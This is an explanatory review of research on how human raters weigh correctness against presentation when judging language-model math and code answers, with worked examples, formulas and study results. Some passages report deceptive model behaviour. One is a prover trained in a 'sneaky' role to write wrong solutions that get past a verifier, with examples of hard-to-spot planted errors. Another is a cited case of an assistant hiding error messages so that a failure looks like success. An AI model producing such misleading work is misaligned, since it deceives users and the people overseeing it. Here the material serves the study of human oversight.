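# Correctness and presentation in human preference judgments of math and code answers

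## What a preference judgment on a math or code answer records

A preference judgment is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Companies and researchers collect many such choices to compare and train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who choose, called raters, may be paid annotators, subject experts or volunteers on a public website. For a cover letter or a travel plan, their opinion is often the only measure of which answer is better. But an answer to a math problem or a programming task can be wrong even if a rater likes the way it reads.

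### Two examples

Take an invented word problem. A shop sells notebooks at €4 each and takes 25% off the price of every notebook after the tenth. How much do 16 notebooks cost? One answer has two lines:

> 10 × €4 + 6 × €3 = €58.
> The 16 notebooks cost €58.

The other answer sets out its work:

> Step 1. Find the reduced price. 25% of €4 is €1, so a reduced notebook costs €3.
> Step 2. Split the order. The discount begins with the tenth notebook, so 9 notebooks cost the full price and 7 cost the reduced price.
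> Step 3. Add the two parts. 9 × €4 = €36 and 7 × €3 = €21, which makes €57.
> Check: 9 + 7 = 16, so the total covers every notebook.
> Final answer: €57

Step 2 is wrong because "after the tenth" means the first ten notebooks are full price. The check at the end is correct but unrelated to the mistake.

The same thing happens in code. Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if the list has no such number. A bare version does the job:

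```
def second_largest(nums):
    s = sorted(set(nums))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

A commented version is easier to follow:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    """Return the second-largest distinct number, or None."""
    # A list with fewer than two numbers has no second-largest
    if len(numbers) < 2:
        return None
    # Sort from largest to smallest
    ordered = sorted(numbers, reverse=True)
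    # The second item is the answer
    return ordered[1]
```

On the list [4, 9, 2], both functions return 4. On [7, 7, 3], the bare one correctly returns 3, but the commented one returns 7 because it never removes duplicates. Programmers call an unusual input like this an edge case.

Correctness here means that an answer passes an independent check, such as comparison with a known result or a set of unit tests (small programs that run code on a given input and check the output). Presentation means everything about an answer that can change without affecting its correctness, including length, layout, comments, tone and amount of explanation. For example, adding comments to the first function or deleting them from the second would not change whether either one is correct.

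Both examples are split pairs, in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. In a matched pair, both answers are correct or both are wrong. For example, if the two-line notebook answer were paired with a four-step answer that also reached €58, a rater who preferred one would be responding to presentation or guessing.

Matched pairs, where both answers are right or both are wrong, are the more common kind, at least on one large site. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Among 2,143 math prompts with a definite answer, both models were right in 67% of cases, exactly one was right in 23%, and both were wrong in about a tenth, so correctness could not have decided most of these votes. When exactly one model was right, raters chose its answer 74% of the time.

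Preferring the better-presented answer can be reasonable. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training with human judgments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats style as crucial to how people learn from what they read. A pupil who is new to percentages will learn more from worked steps than from a single line, but the pupil who reads the €57 answer learns the wrong thing.

### What raters are asked

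Arena (originally Chatbot Arena, later LMArena) is the best-known source of votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side from models whose names stay hidden until the vote, and presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The designers chose comparisons over scores because they thought it difficult to hold so many different people to one grading standard. Each visitor decides what "better" means. A vote for the €57 answer therefore records that one person ranked it above the €58 answer, but not by how much or whether that person checked the arithmetic.

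Unlike the other voting options, "both are bad" measures the answers against a standard outside the pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model it as a threshold: a voter chooses it when even the better answer falls short of some minimum quality. They followed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet during 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better, so "both are bad" votes from 2023 and 2024 do not reflect the same standard.

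Some studies also record how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated which of two answers they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". When participants judged 75 of the comparisons a second time, they favored the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where the original preference had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". The sample was small, and the prompts tested how assistants use what they remember about a person, not math or code. Still, a slight preference seems to predict poorly even what the same rater will choose next time.

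With a rating scale, people score each answer by itself instead of choosing between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices for the same answers to general instructions. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the order implied by the scores did not match the pairwise choice. That figure probably overstates the conflict, because it includes cases where the two scores were equal but one answer was preferred in the pairwise choice, and because raters agreed with one another on only 62.7% of the pairwise choices. People gave denser answers higher scores, but favored accuracy when they saw two answers together.

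The notebook problem suggests one reason. A rater who sees only the four-step answer might well find it complete and tidy and give it a 6. A rater who also sees the short answer can compare €57 with €58 and knows, before doing any arithmetic, that at least one is wrong. Comparing two code answers seldom reveals an error this easily. The two versions of `second_largest` look different, but so would two correct versions, and the disagreement doesn't show until someone runs them on a list for which their outputs differ.

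A right-or-wrong label records only correctness. It can cover a whole answer or, as Lambert explains, each step of a solution. Finer verdicts are harder to get right. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators judged the same 18 AI solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% of the time on which step went wrong first.

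One rater can answer several of these questions. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform where raters can run both programs before they vote. After the overall vote, they can add optional votes on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. A rater can therefore mark one program as more correct and the other as better overall, a trade-off that a single overall vote would not show.

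### Checking the answer without the rater

To study that trade-off, a researcher needs a measure of correctness that does not depend on the rater's opinion. Without one, the researcher cannot distinguish a rater who was misled by a good layout from one who rightly valued clear writing. Math and code provide such a measure. The notebooks cost €58 regardless of how raters vote, and the faulty function always fails on the list [7, 7, 3].

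Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, used this property to build 660 split pairs of short programs. In each pair, the wrong program was an AI solution that had failed a test, and the correct one was written by a person. They removed comments from these pairs by default because comments should not affect which program is correct. They also removed comments from some of their own models' training data, because AI-written comments may make faulty code "sound right". In the example above, this would remove the line saying that the number will be distinct and leave only the sorting step, which does not ensure that. The same benchmark measures speed and security separately. In a matched pair, both functions can be correct while one is much slower, so a developer who picks the faster one is not basing the choice on presentation.

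Math answers are usually checked against an answer key, but visitors to Arena do not supply one. Jung and colleagues therefore had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade the answers to 2,773 prompts. They kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two graders agreed. The 630 they excluded may well include the problems that are hardest to grade, which are also the ones human raters are most likely to misjudge.

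Neither kind of check is perfect. A final answer can be right when the steps are wrong. Someone who takes 10% off the whole notebook order gets €57.60, rounds it to €58 and matches the key. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted real cases into six types. In one, the solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. In another, the "miracle step" of the title, a muddled derivation jumps to the correct result without justification. On 32 questions, chosen because a small model's correct answers to them had all rested on bad reasoning, the rate of such solutions was 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Because the questions were chosen this way, these results don't show the rate for ordinary problems.

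The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied come from newer models and did not go through that filter. About one in six of the solutions with a correct final answer (24 of 154) contained a false step. The reference answer was also incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

Tests miss errors in the same way. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a set, a data type that keeps no order, and still passed all the original tests. When the researchers raised the average to 764 tests per task, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many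 attempts each model had. They also found errors in some of the reference solutions.

More recent figures depend heavily on who wrote the tests and why. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, nearly 20%. Developers had written the original tests to confirm one particular fix. Programming contest tests are designed to break wrong solutions, and a review reported in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) rejected only 4 of 216 programs that had passed tests of that kind.

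These gaps can lead researchers to misread the votes of careful raters. Suppose the only tests for `second_largest` were [4, 9, 2] and [5]. Both versions would pass, and a researcher would record the pair as matched. If a rater had noticed the problem with duplicates and voted for the bare version because of it, the researcher would attribute that vote to a dislike of comments.

### From votes to scores

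A pile of votes becomes a ranking by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score. If *p* is a model's strength, a positive number, then the chance that model *i* beats model *j* in a vote is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

where *r* is the natural logarithm of *p*. The two forms are equivalent, and the second makes it plain that only the difference between scores matters.

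Suppose model X wins 65 of 100 votes against model Y, loses 15 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides makes the result 75 to 25, so X has three times the strength of Y and the gap in *r* is ln 3, or about 1.10. If Y has twice the strength of a third model, Z, the formula predicts that X will beat Z in 6 votes out of 7 (86%), even though no votes have compared X and Z directly. Leaderboards usually stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. On that scale X leads Y by 191 points. Methods differ in how they treat "both are bad" votes, which that paper drops and Zhuo and colleagues count as ties.

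The formula has no term for correctness. A vote raises a model's score by the same amount whether the model won it by getting the sum right or with tidy headings. A variant called style control adds terms for measured features of presentation, such as length.

Leaderboards such as Arena's fit this formula to all their votes and rank the models by score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They train a second model on raters' choices to predict which answers raters will prefer, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula, according to Lambert. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

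## Two steps in a rater's choice: noticing errors and weighing them

A rater might choose the €57 notebook answer for any of three reasons. One rater reads all four steps but doesn't notice that the discount starts one notebook too early. Another sees the mistake but still prefers an answer that shows its work. A third can't follow the arithmetic and assumes that the more careful-looking answer is probably right.

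All three cast the same vote, but a calculator would help the first rater and not the second. A few formulas make it easier to see what we can and cannot infer from a vote about its cause. They are simplified aids to reasoning made for this purpose, not established models of how people judge math or code, though each closely resembles one in published research.

### Missing the error

Suppose that raters who notice an error always vote for the correct answer, and that raters who miss it go by presentation alone. The correct answer then wins a split pair with probability

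$$P = q + (1 - q)s$$

The detection rate, *q*, is the share of cases in which the rater notices which answer is wrong, and *s* is the share of the remaining cases in which presentation favors the correct answer. The value of *s* is 0.5 if neither answer tends to look better, and lower if the wrong answer is usually more polished.

In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analyzed, *P* was 0.74. Rearranging the formula gives *q* = (*P* − *s*)/(1 − *s*), so the detection rate depends on what one assumes about *s*:

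| *s* | Detection rate *q* | Correct votes per 100, error noticed | Correct votes per 100, error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 63 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 48 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 13 | 61 |

At *s* = 0.74, the detection rate is zero. The same result could therefore come from raters who catch three errors in four or from raters who catch none and happen to like the style of the better model. (The calculation counts every other vote as a win for the wrong answer, although some may have been ties.)

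Jung and colleagues noticed that the wrong choices involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. People easily miss errors in problems like these, which fits a low *q*. But raters might also not try to check them at all.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues devised a very similar formula in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013) to find careless workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In their model, a worker copies the true label with some fixed probability. Otherwise the worker follows a habit unrelated to the truth, such as always picking the first option. With two options, that probability corresponds to *q* and the habit to *s*. The model assumes that workers who try always succeed, which *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes as an intentional simplification for studying spam. With math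 and code, many raters try and fail, so a low *q* doesn't necessarily mean low effort.

MACE can estimate each worker's reliability without an answer key by comparing many workers' labels for the same items. On three datasets, its estimates correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a simple measure of agreement. This works because careless workers' guesses are unrelated to the truth and seldom agree. Raters who all prefer tidy answers would tend to make the same mistakes, and MACE could then label the tidy answer correct. An independent check of correctness avoids this problem.

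### Noticing the error and choosing the answer anyway

Now suppose that every rater notices every error but treats correctness as one merit among several. The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to this case:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[a(C_A - C_B) + b(S_A - S_B)]}}$$

*C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *S* is a presentation score, and *a* and *b* are the weights raters give to *C* and *S*. The ratio *a*/*b* is the exchange rate, the number of presentation points that make up for being wrong. When a wrong answer scores exactly that many points higher on presentation than a correct one, raters split evenly between the two.

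A win rate of 74% means odds of 74 to 26, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about 1.05. If the two answers are equally well presented, setting *a* to 1.05 reproduces the 74% without assuming that raters miss any errors. If the wrong answer leads by one point on presentation, any weights with *a* − *b* = 1.05 reproduce it too. The same win rate is therefore consistent with raters who notice about half of all errors and never forgive them, and with raters who notice every error and forgive about a quarter.

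Matched pairs help only partly. When both answers are correct, the *C* terms cancel and we can calculate *b* from the votes. Suppose a one-point lead in presentation wins 60% of matched pairs. Then *b* is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If correct answers still win 74% of the split pairs in which they trail by a point, *a* is about 1.45 and the exchange rate is about 3.6 points.

That calculation assumes that everyone noticed the errors. If only 70% of raters did, the other 30% would choose by presentation and give the correct answer 12 of its 74 votes. The remaining 62 votes would have to come from the 70 raters who noticed, which is 89% of them. That makes *a* about 2.45 and the exchange rate 6 points. If only 57% noticed, all of them would have to choose the correct answer, and no amount of polish could change their choice. An exchange rate calculated from votes alone can therefore be low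 either because raters care little about errors or because they notice few of them.

Researchers who study consumer choices have faced the same ambiguity. In surveys that offer options with different prices and features, some respondents seem to ignore an attribute such as cost. The usual method sorts respondents into groups and fixes the weight on cost at zero in some of them. One study that used this method concluded that 90% of respondents had ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that the zero-weight groups also include people who give cost a small weight. When they let the weight vary among the other respondents in three datasets, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero. The opposite error is also possible, because a model with no zero-weight group will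 assign a small weight to people who ignore cost.

They also point out that anyone who gives cost zero weight has an infinite willingness to pay for everything else. Similarly, a rater who is indifferent to presentation has an infinite exchange rate, so averaging exchange rates across raters can give a meaningless result. Votes on math and code add another difficulty, because raters have to find the errors themselves, whereas a survey prints the price next to each option.

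A trade-off between two qualities is easier to interpret when the person choosing can see both. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before LLMs were in wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. A vote count can't provide a comparable figure for correctness, because nobody knows how many voters noticed the errors.

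For general text, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares overall scores with separate ratings for ten types of error to estimate how much each type lowers the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, so a model that confidently makes something up could score higher than one that refuses to answer.

### Taking polish as evidence

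Raters who cannot check an answer are not necessarily being careless when they trust the polished one. Suppose that a share *g* of correct answers and a share *h* of wrong answers are polished. A rater sees a split pair with one polished and one plain answer and has no other reason to favor either. By Bayes' rule, which turns evidence into a probability, the chance that the polished answer is the correct one is

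$$\frac{g(1-h)}{g(1-h) + h(1-g)}$$

If 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones are polished, this comes to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%, so someone who knows no arithmetic could do quite well by always choosing the more polished answer. If polish is equally common among correct and wrong answers, the chance is 50% and polish is no guide. If 60% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones are polished, the chance falls to 27%, and choosing the more polished answer is wrong almost three times in four. Trusting polish is reasonable only when *g* is larger than *h*.

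Psychologists have asked a similar question about fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. Experiments have found that people more often believe statements they have seen or heard before, that rhyme, or that appear in strong contrast to the background. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, used Bayes' rule to defend this habit. They focused on repetition and assumed that it makes true and false statements equally fluent. Believing a fluent statement is then more accurate than guessing, as long as most of the statements a person has seen or heard are true.

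This defense does not apply to split pairs, in which exactly one answer is correct. There, polish helps a rater identify the correct answer only if correct answers are polished more often than incorrect ones.

Good prose may once have been a rough sign of competence because it required education and editing, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They argue that AI has made it almost effortless. Galdin and Silbert found that tailored job proposals lost their value as a similar sign. Before LLMs, workers who wrote well-tailored proposals had put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job. Afterward, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

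Employers on the same platform seem to have quickly learned to give tailored cover letters less weight. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the site introduced an AI writing tool. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers began to rely more on work histories.

People can learn to distrust fluency. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements that they knew to be true or false. When all the easy-to-read ones were false, participants later judged hard-to-read statements true more often. But they had learned from examples with known answers. Employers get feedback too, because they eventually find out whether the work gets done. A visitor to Arena learns the names of the models after voting, but not which answer was right.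 Without that feedback, raters could keep a habit long after it stops working. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a formula for this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They use a logistic choice like the one above, but base it on what the rater believes after seeing only part of what happened. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so a failed installation can look successful to the user. The equivalent for a pair of answers is to replace *C* with the rater's estimated probability that each answer is correct.

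A rater who cares more about correctness can therefore be more likely to vote for a wrong answer. The rater above thinks the polished answer has a 78% chance of being correct and the plain one 22%. If we ignore any liking for polish itself, this rater chooses the polished answer 64% of the time when the weight on correctness is *a* = 1 and 84% of the time when *a* = 3, even if the polished answer is in fact wrong.

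### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct approach is to ask raters whether each answer is correct and which one they prefer. A rater who votes for the €57 answer has missed the error if they marked it as correct, and has put presentation first if they marked it as wrong. A "not sure" option can identify raters who could not check. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) uses the labels "error", "no error" and "not sure", and requires a written explanation for every "error". Its "not sure" label also covers trivial mistakes and faulty questions, and the final dataset leaves those cases out. A study of why people vote as they do would need to keep them and record why the rater was unsure.

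Asking raters whether an answer is correct may prompt them to check it, so they could detect more errors than they would in an ordinary vote. Other qualities of the answer can also affect their verdict. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports a test in which annotators saw outputs that the same model had written for a different input. Annotators reported more contradictions and factual errors in these outputs, even though swapping the input should not change how often a text contradicts itself. Raters can also miss errors when an answer mentions the right things. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), familiar country names or acronyms can make evaluators think an answer describes the right events when the connections between them are false. A rater who skims for expected terms may sincerely report having checked the answer.

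Researchers can also reveal the right answer before the vote or, for code, show a failing test such as [7, 7, 3]. If raters know that the notebooks cost €58, they no longer need to find the error or guess from the layout. Suppose the correct answer's win rate then rises from 74% to 95%. Missed errors and misplaced trust would account for 21 of the 26 percentage points lost, and the other 5 would reflect what raters prefer when they know the facts. But revealing the answer might also hint at how the researchers want people to vote, which would make presentation look less important than it is.

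Zhang and colleagues did something similar with factual summaries. With no added signal, their 81 participants rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and true texts at 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. When a display showed how much verified evidence supported each text, true texts scored 4.15 points higher than fabrications. The researchers set this display by hand so that it was always right. Their automatic version, tested on 200 AI answers, scored 0.535 at telling true from false, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The participants' ratings suggest that people will use good evidence when they have it, but the study asked them to judge truth, not to choose between answers.

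Researchers can also vary errors and polish independently by writing four versions of an answer: correct and polished, correct and plain, wrong and polished, wrong and plain. Studies with planted errors work this way. Ordinary votes cannot replace these studies, because the models that format most may also reason best. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted a logistic model with weights for bold text, headings and other features to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to Arena. The researchers concluded that their data could not show whether formatting swayed voters or just accompanied better answers, and called for experiments that change only the formatting.

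Such an experiment could also separate missed errors from forgiven ones by making the wrong answer more and more polished. In the illustration above where 57% of raters notice the error and never forgive it, the correct answer's win rate cannot fall below 57%. If instead everyone notices the error and the exchange rate is 3.6 points, the win rate drops to 50% at a gap of 3.6 points and about 27% at a gap of 6. The test fails if polish also hides the error, because fewer raters would then notice it and the win rate could fall below 57% in the first case too. Asking raters whether the plain and polished versions of the same wrong answer are correct would show whether that happens.

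Finally, researchers can give raters more time or better tools, such as a calculator or a way to run the code. If the correct answer then wins more often, some raters had missed the error or been unable to check. If nothing changes, either raters already knew about the error or the help was not good enough. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compares people who checked factual claims unaided with people who had retrieved evidence, AI explanations or both. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.099), but this does not show what extra time would do, since people may spend longest on the hardest claims. Participants with help were also overconfident, with average confidence above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale when they were wrong. Raters who feel this sure of a wrong verdict may not use extra time to recheck it.

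## How well people spot errors in step-by-step arithmetic

Word problems written for schoolchildren are convenient for measuring how often people spot errors, because most adults can check the solutions and each problem has a known answer. In the studies below, raters see one worked solution at a time and judge whether it is right, rather than choosing between two answers. They can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one.

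### The 45-second test

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 15,983 such verdicts for *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Working at OpenAI with models of the GPT-4 generation, they asked whether training a model to solve more problems correctly also makes its solutions harder to check. They use "legibility" to mean how easy a solution is to check.

Seventy-five paid contractors saw grade-school problems with a model's solution and had 45 seconds to press "True" or "False". They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. Their instructions were to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer, to be lenient about language, and to guess if time ran out. One sample problem asks for the total weight of a container with five animals in it, and gives the weights of four of them relative to a pink frog's. The solution includes the statement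 that "the pink frog is a green toad" and adds up the weights in a very roundabout way, but its answer of 260 pounds is correct.

Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Contractors worked for at most four hours and didn't find out which of their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems the model had solved in all or none of its 128 attempts, about a third of the total in each round, so the results don't cover the easiest and hardest problems.

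Contractors judged the reasoning, but they were scored against labels that a program had assigned by checking only whether each final answer was correct. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a false step would be marked as mistaken if the final answer happened to be right.

The researchers started with a model trained on math derivations written by people, and contractors could reliably tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers regardless of whether a person could follow the steps. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

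The contractors became slower and less accurate as a result. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

In the notebook example, the wrong answer is easier to read than the correct one. In this study, a model's solutions overall became more accurate but harder to read. If people had voted on them, the model might well have lost to a weaker one whose work they could follow, although the study did not test this.

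### Training against a small checker

To make the solutions legible again, the researchers trained two models against each other in a prover-verifier game. The prover, a large model, writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model trained with roughly a thousandth of the computing power, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

In each round, the verifier first trains on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the correct solution always counts as the winner, whatever a rater might prefer. The prover then trains in two roles. It is rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. These wrong solutions are used to train the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

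The researchers chose a small verifier as a stand-in for a person who can check a solution but could not have produced it. They were surprised at how well this worked. Solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

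By the last round, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the starting model. The prover solved many more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI says the game kept half of the gain from training for correctness, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40%.

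| Version of the model | Problems solved | Contractors' checking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% (implied) | reliable |
| Trained only for correct answers | about 80% | slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained against the small verifier | about 60% | as accurate as for the starting model |

The paper shows the contractors' accuracy and times only in charts, so the last column is approximate.

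Part of the tax may come from the design. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem while another wrote it up. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary way, with one model doing both jobs, got 22.3%. (Kim and Lee used smaller, weaker models, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

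The loss of accuracy had almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee did no experiments with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, which doesn't establish that a person would judge them more accurately. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so with a solver that is right 57% of the time, about 43% of the translated solutions end in a wrong answer. Raters might find these errors more easily, or they might trust the solutions more because they read well.

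### One wrong step among sound ones

The sneaky solutions give some idea of what makes an error hard to catch. OpenAI's summary follows one problem through several rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then writes that 5 × 9 is 36, a mistake that anyone who knows their multiplication tables can see.

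In the third round, the solution repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, then calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a rater who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The error is in turning the words into an equation, because the solution uses the father's 5 to calculate Shawna's age. The €57 notebook answer has the same kind of flaw.

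Other late solutions contain an ordinary slip where few people would recalculate. In one, two roommates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, sensibly rounds up to 4 gallons, and charges each roommate $100. The division should give 2.875, which means 3 gallons and $75 each. Everything after the division follows logically, and the rounding makes the size of the error harder to see.

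Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. Over the rounds, the average score rose while the lowest score in each solution stayed very low, meaning that more of each solution was sound but at least one clear flaw remained. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, so a rater who missed one could still catch another.

People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions at first and a smaller share in later rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed" because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could have made the contractors miss more errors in later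 rounds.

### Checking without a time limit

The 2024 study is now largely out of date as a guide to what models can do, because Llama 3.3, an openly available model, solves about 95% of the problems in GSM8K, the standard collection of grade-school word problems. Researchers still use these problems to study people who check the solutions.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to each check ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step, a wrong unit conversion or a value misread from the problem. Students who called a solution incorrect also had to say which step was wrong.

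Some students read the reasoning as ordinary text. Others used one of three interactive layouts that showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simplified code, or a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
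| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The students' verdicts overstate how well they spotted errors, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong and a student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%. Identifying the faulty step is a stricter test, and students reading ordinary text did so at most two-thirds of the time. Some students who correctly rejected a solution must have been guessing or objecting to the wrong step.

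Presentation can help people find errors as well as hide them. With each of the three interactive layouts, people gave more accurate verdicts and located errors more accurately than with ordinary text, although the differences in time could be due to chance. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, probably by mistake in copying, but its separate comparisons between layouts differ as expected.

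Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) recruited 80 adults online and showed each of them four solutions by Llama 3.3, two correct and two containing the model's own errors. The best-performing quarter of participants earned a bonus. Those who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 68% of the solutions correctly. A second group read a structured version that split the reasoning into labeled, self-contained steps and let them click to see how the steps were connected. This group judged 62% correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

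Participants detected wrong solutions at a lower rate than these overall accuracy figures suggest. If the first group had accepted every correct solution, an overall accuracy of 68% would mean that they caught only 36% of the wrong ones. They may have caught more and rejected some correct solutions. But only 24 of the 43 people in this group recognized any mistake, so even if all 24 had caught both wrong solutions, the detection rate would be at most 56%. The same reasoning gives a range of about 24% to 35% for the structured version. Across the two groups, more than half of the participants caught neither of the two wrong solutions.

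Several differences could explain why Zhou and colleagues' students did better. They had all taken a math course beyond high school, and they may have started to expect errors after seeing several wrong solutions in a row. The few problems that Llama 3.3 gets wrong are also probably harder or more confusing than average.

Schröppel's participants rated the structured version easier to use than ordinary text (an average of 6.09 out of 7, versus 5.69) and more useful (5.83 versus 5.43). They felt better equipped to check the solutions but showed no sign of checking them any better. How clear a rater finds an answer is therefore a poor predictor of whether they would notice a mistake in it.

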